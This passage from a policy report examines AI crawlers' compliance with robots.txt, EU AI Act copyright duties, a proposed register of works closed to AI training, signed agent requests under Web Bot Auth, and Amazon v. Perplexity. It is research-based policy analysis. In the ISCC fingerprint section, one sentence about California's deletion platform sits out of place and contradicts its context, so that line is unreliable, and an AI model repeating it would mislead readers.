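The researchers then asked chatbots to open the pages. The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta obeyed robots.txt. But apps in ChatGPT's store used 23 crawlers run by other companies, and 20 of those never requested the file. Of the other three, one usually skipped it, one had a bug, and only one read and followed it.

| Purpose of the crawler | Obeyed | Did not obey |
|---|---|---|
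| Collecting training data | GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot, Meta-ExternalAgent | Bytespider |
| Building a search index | Amazonbot, Applebot, OAI-SearchBot | None observed |
| Opening pages for a user | Built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta; 1 of 23 third-party crawlers | At least 20 of 23 third-party crawlers |

The uninvited visits probably make compliance look better than it is, because the researchers could count only crawlers that identified themselves and would have missed any disguised as ordinary browsers.

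Kim and colleagues (2025) tried three versions of robots.txt on their own servers and tracked 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. It also varied with the type of bot, as *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work. Bots from search-optimisation firms complied most, search engines' crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI bots were in between. Search-optimisation firms have a good reason not to annoy website owners, who are their customers. Some apparent violations came from impostors using a well-behaved crawler's name.

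AI companies disagree about whether robots.txt covers pages a user asks for. According to PPC Land, OpenAI and Perplexity say it may not apply to their user-triggered crawlers, while Anthropic says all three of its bots respect it. OpenAI's position is reasonable when someone pastes in an address they could have opened themselves, but weaker when an AI agent opens dozens of pages the user never chose. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies, found that 15 percent of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses.

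### How refused pages still reach chatbots

A chatbot can repeat a page that its own crawler never visited. To trace which crawlers supply such pages, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, built 20 websites about invented people and companies and gave each visitor different details. If Google's crawler read that Alice came from New York and Brave's read that she came from Los Angeles, a chatbot's answer would show which crawler had supplied the page. Each detail came from a pool of at least a thousand, and the researchers counted only matches on two or more details, because the chance of guessing two correctly was about one in a million.

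Researchers questioned 22 chatbots in March and April 2026 and got usable answers from 18. Ten of those repeated details that websites had given only to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, and often the chatbot's maker did not run that search engine. Claude, for example, repeated text given to Brave's crawler. A newspaper that refuses Anthropic's crawlers but admits Brave's may therefore still appear in Claude's answers. Six chatbots used text that the websites had given to visitors that looked like ordinary browsers, which a robots.txt rule cannot single out by name.

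After two months the researchers took half the websites offline and gave the rest a robots.txt file that refused all crawlers. Twelve of the 18 chatbots still returned content from both groups, and only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped returning content from either. The twelve did not necessarily break any rules, because crawlers had collected the pages while the websites were open, and robots.txt has no command for deleting old copies. The researchers did not test websites that had refused crawlers from the start, where compliance might look better.

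### What outsiders cannot see

Website owners can see from their logs that a crawler fetched a page, but not whether the company later trained a model on it. Companies say they do not train on pages collected for AI search, but Liu and colleagues point out that website owners cannot verify or enforce this. The token that four AI companies backed in October 2026 makes the problem worse. It denies permission for training but still allows fetching, so researchers can no longer detect a violation by watching for a visit.

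Even a lawsuit may not reveal whether an AI company trained on a publisher's work. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google partly over the alleged use of its articles to train Gemini. Advocate General Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had used them (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and Szpunar suggests that rightsholders use it to check whether companies respected their refusals. But the official template asks large providers to name only the top 10 percent of scraped domains by amount of content, so a regional newspaper might not appear even if a company had trained on all its articles.

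### What the AI Act adds

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must identify and follow reservations of rights made under Article 4(3) of the copyright directive. The Act's preamble extends this to any provider that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

The duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

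These powers will not settle individual complaints. According to the preamble, the Commission's AI Office should check whether a provider has a proper policy but not examine the training data work by work. A photographer who suspects that a company ignored a refusal would still have to sue.

The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice turns the duty into specific commitments. Signatories promise to follow robots.txt, not to bypass paywalls and other technical protections, to exclude known piracy sites, to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to accept complaints from rightsholders. The code also encourages signatories that run search engines to make sure that refusing training does not harm a website's place in search results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

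Lawenda points out that signing alone does not amount to complying with copyright law. Rightsholders may also reserve their rights in other appropriate ways, and the Commission is preparing a list of accepted ones.

### When a refusal is machine-readable

German courts have disagreed about refusals written in ordinary language in Robert Kneschke's case against LAION, whose dataset links 5.85 billion images to captions, according to Zeitgeistish. In 2024 the lower court in Hamburg suggested that software might be able to read such a refusal. The appeal court judged Kneschke's reservation by the technology available in 2021 and rejected it. It required no particular format and mentioned robots.txt and TDMRep among the options under discussion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026), and has not yet ruled.

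Szpunar takes a similar view in the Like Company case, C-250/25. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains that he accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as ways to refuse training, and would also accept written terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. Companies that sell language models would have trouble arguing that software can't do this, since their own products process written English.

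Counting websites' written terms as opt-outs would add few refusals on most of the web. Lawenda estimated that it would increase the number of German websites that opt out by only about 5 percent. But it could matter more for the pages that AI companies use. Chowdhury cites an audit of C4, a widely used training dataset, which found that websites' terms restricted 45 percent of the content. Those terms often contradicted the same website's robots.txt, so a crawler would also need a rule for choosing between them.

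### When a chatbot retrieves an article

Like Company also complains that Gemini reproduced its articles in answers between June 2023 and May 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Its case is the first about generative AI to reach the Court. Szpunar thinks press publishers' rights cover live retrieval by a chatbot, but protect only an article's wording, not the news it reports.

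According to KIberblick, he describes two situations in which copying could infringe those rights. In one, the chatbot gains access unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall or a block on scraping. In the other, its answer recognisably repeats so much of the article's wording that people no longer need to read the original. If the judges agree, a newspaper that wants to keep its articles out of chatbots' answers would have a stronger case by blocking crawlers as well as refusing them in a file. The judges have started deliberating but have not set a date for their ruling.

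Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar relies on 34 assumptions about the market and gives no source for 18 of them. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but no competition authority has found that they can. A right to refuse is worth much less to a newspaper that depends on Google for most of its readers.

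### American courts

American copyright law has no equivalent to Article 4(3), so website owners have sued under other laws. One of these bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In *Healthcare Advocates v. Harding* (2007), a federal court in Pennsylvania treated robots.txt as such a measure on the facts of that case, but found that the defendants had not bypassed it. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York rejected a similar claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI. He reasoned that robots.txt does not control access to a website, just as a sign asking people to keep off the grass does not control access to a lawn.

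The main US federal law against hacking probably doesn't help website owners either. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court found that collecting data from public web pages was unlikely to violate it. A lower court later ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, so website owners may have a better chance with contract claims. But they would have to show that the crawler's operator had agreed to the terms, which is hard if the crawler only visited a public page. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) concludes that ignoring robots.txt is "not clearly illegal".

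A company that ignores robots.txt can still lose a copyright case over the copying itself. But the court would have to decide whether the copying was fair use, and the site's refusal in robots.txt might make little difference to that decision.

### Blocking crawlers and charging them

A website can refuse to send its pages to a crawler, regardless of the law. In October 2024 Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites, first as an ordinary browser and then under two names associated with Anthropic's crawlers. At least 1,433 websites blocked those names. Only 35 of them also refused the two crawlers in robots.txt, so surveys of robots.txt miss many refusals.

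Blocking crawlers also has limits. A newspaper that blocks Google's mixed-use crawler disappears from Google's search results. Blocking by name fails against crawlers that pose as browsers, although network companies can look for other signs, such as unusual patterns of visits. Site owners also may not know which crawlers they are blocking. Cloudflare had not published the list of crawlers covered by its one-click block, so Liu and colleagues sent requests under hundreds of names and found that it stopped 17 AI crawlers.

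Since July 2025 Cloudflare has also tested Pay Per Crawl, which lets a website allow, block or charge each crawler it identifies. A crawler that has to pay receives the error code 402, "Payment Required", with a price, and Cloudflare handles the payment. Chowdhury's pricing proposal includes a sample charge of a fifth of a cent per page. At that price, an AI company could fetch 100,000 newspaper articles for $200 and keep using them for years. Cloudflare has concluded that the number of fetches is a poor measure of value, and in July 2026 it announced an experiment that pays publishers when their content appears in an answer.

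Cloudflare now defines a permission signal, writes it into customers' files, decides which crawlers to verify, blocks the others and collects the fees. It also publishes influential statistics on how many pages AI companies fetch for each visitor they send back, and Chowdhury notes that it sells the remedy for the imbalance it measures. Combining these roles makes the signal much more effective, because a crawler that ignores it can lose access to a large part of the web at once.

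But Cloudflare's control over access also leaves crawler operators with few places to appeal. If Cloudflare classified a new search engine's crawler as a training crawler, the search engine might lose access to thousands of websites whose owners had never considered whether to block it, and Cloudflare could gain a paying customer. There is no evidence that Cloudflare has misclassified a crawler to gain a customer. Publishers can leave Cloudflare, but crawler operators cannot avoid it without losing access to the websites that use it.

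Cloudflare's evidence can also damage an AI company's reputation. In August 2025 it accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to reach pages whose owners had refused access to its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed this. Cloudflare sells protection against crawlers, so it has an interest in finding such cases, but its findings may still be right.

### What public promises are worth

In Liu and colleagues' test, companies' promises were a fairly good guide to how their crawlers behaved. Six of the seven crawlers that obeyed robots.txt belonged to companies that had promised to follow it, and the researchers found no such promise from ByteDance. But this does not show that the promises changed the companies' behaviour, because companies may promise only what they already intend to do.

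A company can also withdraw its promise to obey robots.txt. ChatGPT's assistant obeyed the file when the researchers tested it in November 2024, but PPC Land reports that OpenAI later removed the commitment for ChatGPT-User from its documentation. Most of the 203 artists whom Liu and colleagues surveyed did not trust AI companies to respect robots.txt. Their distrust seems reasonable for apps that open pages on a user's behalf, but not for the large companies' training crawlers.

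Promises are more useful where a regulator can punish a company for breaking them. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive statements, so a company that publicly promised to obey robots.txt but secretly ignored it would take a legal risk that a company that made no promise would avoid.

### Steward or sanction

Liu, Kim and Seiden all used robots.txt in their tests, and it has the same steward for every crawler. Some crawlers obeyed it and others never requested it, so who the steward is cannot explain the difference.

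Legal penalties do not fully explain why companies obey either. Seven crawlers obeyed Liu and colleagues' files before the AI Act's duty took effect, while ByteDance's did not, although the company has large businesses in Europe and the United States. What a company loses by obeying seems to matter as well. A company that skips one website loses very little training material, and only 1.3 percent of the websites on Lawenda's lists opted out. But a product looks broken when it fails to open a page that a customer has asked for, and OpenAI withdrew its promise to obey for such requests. Training crawlers may obey less often if many more websites with valuable content refuse them.

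Privacy signals are better evidence of what sanctions do. The W3C has worked on both Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control, but companies can be fined only for ignoring the second. Many websites still ignore it, so fines have a limited effect when companies rarely face them.

Who runs a signal can still affect whether AI companies are penalized for ignoring it. The EU's code of practice names the IETF's version of robots.txt, and a regulator would probably be more reluctant to enforce a format that one company could rewrite. A company can also penalize violations itself, as Cloudflare does, but only on websites that use its network.

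All of these crawler tests predate August 2026, when the Commission gained its powers. Repeating them now would help separate the two explanations. If Bytespider began to obey the same file under the same steward, the threat of a fine would be a likely reason.

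## Should a public body keep a register of works closed to AI training?

Suppose a freelance photographer sells a picture to a newspaper whose website disallows AI training, and a blogger copies it to a site that allows every crawler. The newspaper's restriction does not cover the copy, and the photographer may not know the copy exists. Many websites also remove metadata from the images they publish, so a restriction stored in the image file could be lost.

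A register of works could extend the photographer's refusal to such copies. The European Commission published a study of this idea in July 2026 and plans a pilot with the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), the agency that registers EU trade marks and designs.

### What the Commission's study recommends

The European Commission hired two consultancies, Capgemini España and Visionary Analytics, in April 2025. Its tender notice, *Study to assess the feasibility of a central registry* (2025), estimated the contract's value at €300,000 and required an assessment of both a central register and a network of linked ones. The consultancies combined desk research with interviews, a survey and a workshop, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. They found that existing opt-outs were fragmented and often ineffective, and that AI developers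 sometimes received contradictory signals.

An EU study found an EU-wide register technically feasible but called for a pilot before any wider launch (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). The pilot would link a central search tool to industry or national bodies that handle registrations. A Commission official described this design at a conference in September (McCarthy, 2026, *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*). The EUIPO would run the central part, while bodies such as collecting societies would enrol rightsholders. A photographer could then register through a familiar organisation, and an AI developer would have only one place to search.

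Using the register would be optional, and other ways of refusing AI training would remain valid. The register would not be used to store the works, sell licences or decide who owns what.

The Commission has not committed to a permanent register. It will consider the study alongside the EUIPO's own work on copyright databases, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's *New study on the establishment of an EU-level text and data mining*. It also held a wider copyright consultation that closed on 3 November (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)). Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), prepared for that consultation, proposes an EU register of opt-outs together with a common standard. Creative Commons promotes open access, so support for a register isn't limited to people who want to restrict AI training.

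### How a photograph would get into the register

The study favours the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open method of computing fingerprints that became an international standard in 2024. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes a code with several parts:

| Part | What it represents |
|---|---|
| Meta-code | The title and other descriptive information, where available |
| Semantic-code | The meaning of the content |
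| Content-code | The picture, text or sound itself |
| Data-code | The raw bytes of the file |
| Instance-code | The exact file, so that software can detect any change |

The content-code matters most for finding copies of a photograph. Software computes it in three steps:

1. It shrinks the picture to a grid of 32 by 32 grey pixels.
2. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the grid as a mixture of wave patterns, and keeps the 64 values for the broadest patterns.
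3. It finds the median of those values, then writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for each of the others.

The resulting 64 bits describe the picture's broad areas of light and dark. Compressing or resizing the picture mainly changes its fine detail, so most of the bits stay the same. In California's deletion platform, even a small change to the input produces a different hash.

The photographer's browser can compute the code, so the picture never has to leave the computer. The photographer then creates a record containing the code and the refusal. When an AI developer's crawler downloads the copy from the blog, the developer's software computes a code from it and searches the register for codes that differ in only a few bits. If it finds the photographer's record, it leaves the picture out of the training data. This works even though the blogger renamed the file and the metadata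 has disappeared.

The photographer can change the answer later by editing that one record. But software can check the record only after downloading the picture, because it needs the file to compute the fingerprint. The study therefore describes a second service, a list of whole websites closed to text and data mining, which crawlers could check before they visit.

CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot, has tested much of this technology on works that are in the public domain or under open licences. It recorded about 6.5 million of them in 18 months. McCarthy, who worked on the project, writes that a small computer such as a Mac mini can hold and search a full copy of the register. This is encouraging for AI developers, who would have to check billions of files. But the project had only five data suppliers, among them the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, and they had little reason to make false claims.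 A register of refusals would have to deal with millions of individual creators, some in dispute with each other.

### Wrong matches and false claims

A developer has to decide how many bits may differ before two codes no longer count as a match. Suppose the register holds 10 million pictures and the developer checks the 5.85 billion images in LAION's dataset, which means 5.85 × 10¹⁶ comparisons. If the codes of unrelated pictures were as random as 64 coin tosses, the chance that two of them differ in at most *d* bits would be:

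P(d) = [C(64,0) + C(64,1) + … + C(64,d)] / 2⁶⁴

Here C(64,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 64.

| Differing bits allowed | Chance of a false match per comparison | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.003 |
| 4 | 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁴ | About 2,200 |
| 8 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | About 16 million |

Even 16 million false matches would affect less than 0.3 percent of the dataset. The true number of false matches would probably be higher, because many photographs look alike in outline, with a bright sky above darker ground. Longer codes would reduce the number, and ISCC allows up to 256 bits. A developer loses little by skipping a picture unnecessarily. But some owners want AI systems to learn from their pictures, and they would not know that a stranger's refusal had excluded their pictures.

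Stricter matching misses more real copies. Wolters Kluwer's article, which is enthusiastic about the technology, says ISCC can recognise a work after cropping and minor edits. But if the blogger had used only one corner of the flooded street photo, the areas of light and dark would be quite different, and the content-code would probably not match. A mirror image could also go unmatched, and the photographer would have no way of noticing.

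The register could also contain false entries. Since it would not decide who owns a work, a stranger could enter the photographer's picture, or a museum's scan of a 300-year-old painting, and refuse training on it. CommonsDB's suppliers sign their declarations with certificates that identify them under the EU's eIDAS rules. Signed claims can still be false, but people may be less willing to lie under their own names. The register could also check new refusals against CommonsDB and question any for works already declared free to use.

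An impostor could do more harm by withdrawing a refusal than by making one. A false refusal would keep developers from using one picture until somebody corrected it. But if an impostor withdrew the photographer's refusal, companies could train on the picture, and restoring the entry would not undo the training. So it would make sense to check identities most carefully when someone asks to change a "no" to a "yes". The study also covers redress and dispute procedures, according to Wolters Kluwer, but a court would still have to settle disagreements about ownership.

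### Who would run the register

Anyone who has a copy of a work can compute its code, so nobody has to issue the codes. Common Crawl's *CommonsDB, ISCC, Spaghetti, and Meatballs* points out that Europe could therefore link its many rights databases without first settling who issues the codes. This makes responsibility easier to divide among several stewards than it is for domain names.

A study that the EUIPO published in May 2026 recommends a shared search layer, with the working name "CopyrightView", that would leave existing databases in control of their own records. The EUIPO already runs a similar service for more than 140 million trade marks.

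The Commission's study covers several governance options, but *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) argues that neither that study nor the EUIPO's settles who should govern the system. The paper proposes many registers, each run by organisations that know the works and can correct mistakes. The EUIPO would set the standards, certify the registers that meet them and combine their records so that a developer could search them all at once. Both authors have an interest in this plan. Keller's think tank led CommonsDB, and Posth's company, Liccium, helped build it and might find customers among the new registers.

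Certification would put the EUIPO in charge of a list of trusted registers, because developers could ignore any register it rejected. A register that lost its certificate should therefore have a right of appeal, which certificate authorities don't have when browsers remove them from their trusted lists. The risk of government interference seems smaller with many registers than with one. If a government persuaded one register to delete a hostile newspaper's refusals, the newspaper could enter them in another. The ISCC Foundation has also proposed public logs that registers can add to but not rewrite. If the logs covered each refusal, they could reveal a secret deletion, much as public logs revealed that Symantec had improperly issued website certificates.

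The combined index is probably the part that most needs a public body to run it, because creators have to rely on it for decades and private registers have not lasted that long.

### What happened to private registers

The best-known private register belonged to Spawning, a start-up whose founders included artists. In 2022 it released Have I Been Trained?, a tool that let people search LAION's dataset for their pictures and refuse training. Stability AI agreed to respect the refusals in a later version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. By March 2023 the register covered about 80 million works. Most came from platforms such as Shutterstock and ArtStation rather than from individual artists, so consent was largely delegated here too. The register mainly identified works by web address, so a copy at a different address needed its own entry.

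Spawning's Do Not Train registry was discontinued after the company apparently stopped operating in 2025. There seems to be no public account of what happened to its entries or whether any developer still respects them. Artists who relied on it may have lost their protection without knowing. A reply from Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom (2026), shows that the Commission nevertheless included the registry in a consultation on opt-out methods in December 2025.

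OpenAI announced its own tool, Media Manager, in May 2024. Creators would have used it to identify their works and tell OpenAI whether it could train on them. OpenAI missed its target of having the tool ready by 2025 and does not appear to have released it since. Media Manager would have applied only to OpenAI, which could have changed the rules without anyone else's agreement. The shared token that OpenAI backed in October 2026 does not meet the same need, because a photographer needs control of a website's robots.txt file to use it.

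RSL Media's 2026 Human Consent Registry covers people's identity and likeness rather than their works. File fingerprints are much less useful here because an image generator can produce a new picture of an actor that matches no existing photograph, so software would have to recognise the face. The relevant law may also differ. Creative Commons argues that personality rights are a better basis than copyright for dealing with deepfakes, realistic fabricated images or recordings of people.

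### Approving signals that others have made

A public body could instead decide which signals AI companies should follow and leave others to run them. The EU's code of practice commits its signatories to follow robots.txt, protocols that standards bodies have adopted, and others that are technically workable, widely adopted and "generally agreed" through discussions at EU level. The Commission opened a consultation on these protocols on 11 December 2025, according to *European Commission launches consultation on AI Act opt-out protocols* (2025) by CEPIC, which represents picture agencies.

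The Commission wants to publish a list of agreed protocols. According to its questionnaire, which appears with the reply from Open Future (2026), rightsholders may still use any other appropriate method. The list would therefore set the minimum companies must check, without limiting how rightsholders can refuse permission.

Agreement has been hard to reach. Bitkom's *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions* assessed seven methods and found none mature or widely adopted enough to become a standard. The Commission held a workshop on 2 June 2026 and published a summary about a week later, according to CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026). *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from a technology trade association's policy project, reports that participants from all sides disagreed and that the Commission postponed the second workshop. No list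 had appeared by early September.

The article objects to two of the seven methods in particular, TDMRep and a format from the Creator Assertions Working Group that attaches refusals to individual files. It says that websites routinely strip metadata and that metadata cannot reliably show who owns a work. Both points are fair, but the first is also a good reason to use fingerprints. The article argues that the Commission should leave the choice to standards bodies such as the IETF, whose working group has yet to agree on a vocabulary after nearly two years. It also says the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. If so, the Commission made it harder to claim that any result was generally agreed.

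The requirement for general agreement gives AI companies something close to a veto. If they reject every format that would reduce their training material, the code's specific commitments may never extend far beyond robots.txt. There is no evidence that they objected for this reason, and the law would still require them to respect other valid refusals.

Britain has shelved its plan for an AI training opt-out and is collecting more evidence before it changes the law. In December 2024 its government favoured a copyright exception that would let AI companies train on works they could lawfully access unless the owners refused, and it considered a "do not train" register as one way to refuse. Pinsent Masons explains that respondents thought opting out would be a great burden for individuals and small firms, and impossible across many platforms and copies. The government also worried that existing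 tools were not standardised or precise enough. Fingerprints might have eased the problem of copies, but creators would still have had to act to keep a right they already had.

### Objections to a register

STM's *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* warns that a register would be expensive to build and maintain. STM represents scientific publishers, who usually control their own websites and would gain less from a register than a freelance photographer would. CommonsDB suggests that storing and searching the records is cheap, but dealing with people costs more. If one entry in a thousand led to a dispute that took an official two hours, a register of 10 million pictures would generate 20,000 hours of work, enough to occupy about 12 people for a year. The EUIPO gets most of its income from fees paid by trade mark and design owners, who might reasonably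 ask why they should pay for the register.

The burden on small creators depends on how registration works. The study recommends both online forms and bulk registration, so a collecting society could enter a member's whole catalogue at once. Photographers who belong to no society could use software to fingerprint a folder of pictures. But many would never hear of the register, and few residents used California's deletion platform in its first months despite its publicity budget.

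The European Writers' Council (2026) says that all authors want to opt out, and concludes that the EU should abolish the exception. "All" is probably too strong, but if most authors do want to opt out, the law has the wrong default, and a register would be a slow and expensive way to record what legislators could have assumed. A register makes more sense if creators' wishes vary widely, but nobody has good evidence on whether they do.

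STM also objects that a register would not make AI companies comply. Anonymous crawlers could ignore it, as fraudulent callers ignore do-not-call lists. A dated entry would make it harder for companies subject to EU law to argue that they could not have found the refusal. But, as the writers' council says of existing opt-outs, authors could not check compliance unless companies disclosed the titles they used.

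How developers search the register affects how much a regulator can learn. If they sent every query to the EUIPO, it would have a record of who checked and when, but it would also learn a lot about their training data. If they downloaded a full copy, as CommonsDB allows, they could search faster and in private, but the EUIPO would know only that they had the list. Regulators could require regular downloads, as American telemarketing rules do, and inspect a developer's records if they suspected a violation.

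The oldest objection is based on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids countries to make authors' rights depend on formalities such as registration. The writers' council argues that technical obstacles to opting out violate the convention. It still supports ISCC, because authors can compute a code as soon as they finish a manuscript. An optional register seems compatible with the treaty. Every opt-out also requires some action from the author, so the objection applies at least as much to the EU's exception itself. But developers may check only the register and treat every unlisted work as available. To prevent this, the law creating the register should state that a missing entry does not count as permission.

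## Who decides which AI agents and content labels are trusted?

AI companies could use a register of works to check which pictures to leave out of training. When an AI agent visits a website, the owner needs to know who sent it and whether to let it in, and people looking at a news photograph may want to know whether it came from a camera or an AI model. Companies are building trust lists for both purposes.

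### How an AI agent signs its requests

Suppose a reader asks an AI agent to find last month's flood reports on the regional newspaper's website. With Web Bot Auth, the draft IETF standard for signed requests, the newspaper's server can check who operates the agent. Cloudflare proposed the method in May 2025, and it works in five steps:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its own website.
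2. The agent signs parts of each request with the matching secret key. It adds the signature, an expiry time and the operator's address.
3. The newspaper's server fetches the public key from that address.
4. The server uses that key to check the signature.
5. The newspaper, or the company that carries its traffic, decides whether to let the agent in.

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, gives its address in this header:

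```
Signature-Agent: "https://shopify.com"
```

The last step is a separate decision because keys are only "a pseudonymous form of identity", as Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) puts it. A fraudster could buy a domain name, publish a key and sign every request correctly. But the newspaper could block that key without blocking anyone else.

A signature doesn't identify the user either. Amazon's AgentCore platform runs agents for other businesses and at first signed all their requests with one key. It planned to give each business its own key so that a website could block one business's agents without blocking the others.

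### Cloudflare's lists and the charge of gatekeeping

Cloudflare keeps two lists of automated visitors it trusts. Verified bots are mostly crawlers and similar services that one company directs, while signed agents, such as ChatGPT's agent, act for individual users. *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* (Nemethi, 2025) explains that operators had to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. Cloudflare removed agents when their traffic stopped and restored them when it resumed.

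Nemethi, who writes for a website that promotes AI agents, approves of the signatures but objects to Cloudflare's role. Cloudflare checks the signatures, sets the policy and sells the tools for acting on the results, so new agents depend on one company for a widely accepted sign that they can be trusted. The traffic minimum could be particularly hard on new agents, because an agent that websites block for not being on the list may never get enough traffic to join it.

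Cloudflare's answer is that anyone can publish a rival list. In the format it proposes, a registry is a text file with one address per line:

```
# Crawlers for academic research
https://crawler.example.org/bot

# Agents that act for users
https://agent.example.com/card
```

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), a draft by two Cloudflare employees and one Amazon employee, describes the "card" that each address leads to. On it, the operator can state the agent's name, a contact, the robots.txt rules it follows, its purpose, how many requests to expect and whether a user triggers the visits. Operators write their own cards, so a dishonest operator can lie about all of this. The draft recommends describing the agent's purpose in a shared vocabulary, such as the unfinished one from the IETF's AI Preferences group.

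A university could use this format to list research crawlers, and a press association could list agents that respect its members' terms. The newspaper could import both lists, as a Cloudflare demonstration program allows. This is the easy multi-homing that Farrell and Simcoe describe, and it should make it harder for one registry to dominate.

There is little evidence so far that independent curators are competing with Cloudflare. Cloudflare cited public lists of crawlers' names and internet addresses that website owners already import as a model for such curators, but the only working registry of agents it named was its own. Vercel, which hosts websites, publishes a directory of bots it has verified. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth and lets shops look up the keys of shopping agents that Visa has approved. Both are alternatives to Cloudflare, but they are also run by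 companies with products to sell. A list of trusted agents is harder for volunteers to run than a list of unwanted crawlers, which they can compile from their server logs, because someone has to check applicants and deal with complaints.

Using several registries also creates a problem. If the newspaper admits any agent that appears on at least one list, its security depends on the least careful registry. If it admits only agents that appear on every list, any one registry can keep an agent out.

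Guerreiro and colleagues allow registries to require a login, which protects confidential entries but could make it harder for an operator to discover that its agent is missing. They also describe an optional service that notifies websites when a registry adds or removes an agent. This would help websites react quickly to a stolen key, but a mistaken removal would spread just as fast. The draft does not require a registry to give reasons or hear appeals.

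### The case for letting users' agents in

Even if an agent signs its requests honestly, the newspaper can refuse it. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that website owners should need a good reason to refuse an agent. Most of the group are academics in philosophy, law and computer science, but Boulos works at the AI company Imbue.

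They start from the idea that access can be delegated. If a subscriber may read the newspaper's articles, an agent that fetches them for the subscriber is exercising the subscriber's right and doesn't need its own. They compare the agent to a patient's representative, who makes medical decisions on the patient's behalf. The agent must stay within the task it was given, so it may not also collect training data for the company that made it.

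Pattison and colleagues argue that a newspaper may forbid subscribers to share a login with a friend but not with an agent, because the friend might otherwise have bought a subscription, whereas the agent would never have been a customer. This is true of the agent but not of the company behind it, which may charge users for the service and compete with the newspaper's website for their attention.

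The second principle, transparency, applies to both agents and websites. Agents should identify themselves and show that a user has authorised them, but they need not reveal who the user is on sites that people can visit anonymously. Websites should disclose which agents they block and why. At present, a website owner can secretly slow an agent down, and the user may blame the agent.

Under the third principle, proportional restriction, a website may restrict agents only to address a concrete risk. The restriction must reduce that risk, there must be no milder measure that works as well, and its harms must not outweigh its benefits. Legitimate reasons include limiting server costs, preventing fraud, and protecting other people's privacy or places meant for humans. In March 2026, Wikipedia volunteers banned an agent called TomWikiAssist, which had been writing and editing articles. Pattison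 and colleagues consider such a ban compatible with their principles. They do not accept protecting a website from competitors as a reason for restricting agents.

Website owners' most serious objection is that agents use their servers without bringing in money. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one question may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. At that rate, if one visitor in 20 switched to an agent, a website's traffic would nearly double. A newspaper would have to pay for the extra capacity while showing its advertisements to fewer people.

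Pattison and colleagues would let websites limit agents in order to control server costs, but they doubt that lost advertising revenue is a good enough reason. They note that users may legally block advertisements, but websites may also legally turn away people who use ad blockers, so the comparison does not show that websites must serve agents. They suggest that agents could pay small amounts for access but acknowledge having no complete economic plan. Until such payments are common, a duty to admit agents could hurt small publishers much more than the large platforms the paper mainly criticises.

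### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity are fighting over this question in court. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Amazon told Perplexity to keep its agents out. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if Comet had signaled when it was active, but Comet did not.

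Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the main US federal law against hacking and a similar Californian law. A district judge issued an injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the appeals court suspended it and then overturned it on 4 August. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that the hacking law applies to a person who gains entry to a computer. On the evidence so far, that person was the user, and Perplexity's AI assistant was only a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject that interpretation, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

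The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that it created security risks. But according to Perplexity, Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce those risks.

The ruling does not give agents a general right of access. The Ninth Circuit left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws or on different facts, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore forbid customers from using agents and close the accounts of those who do.

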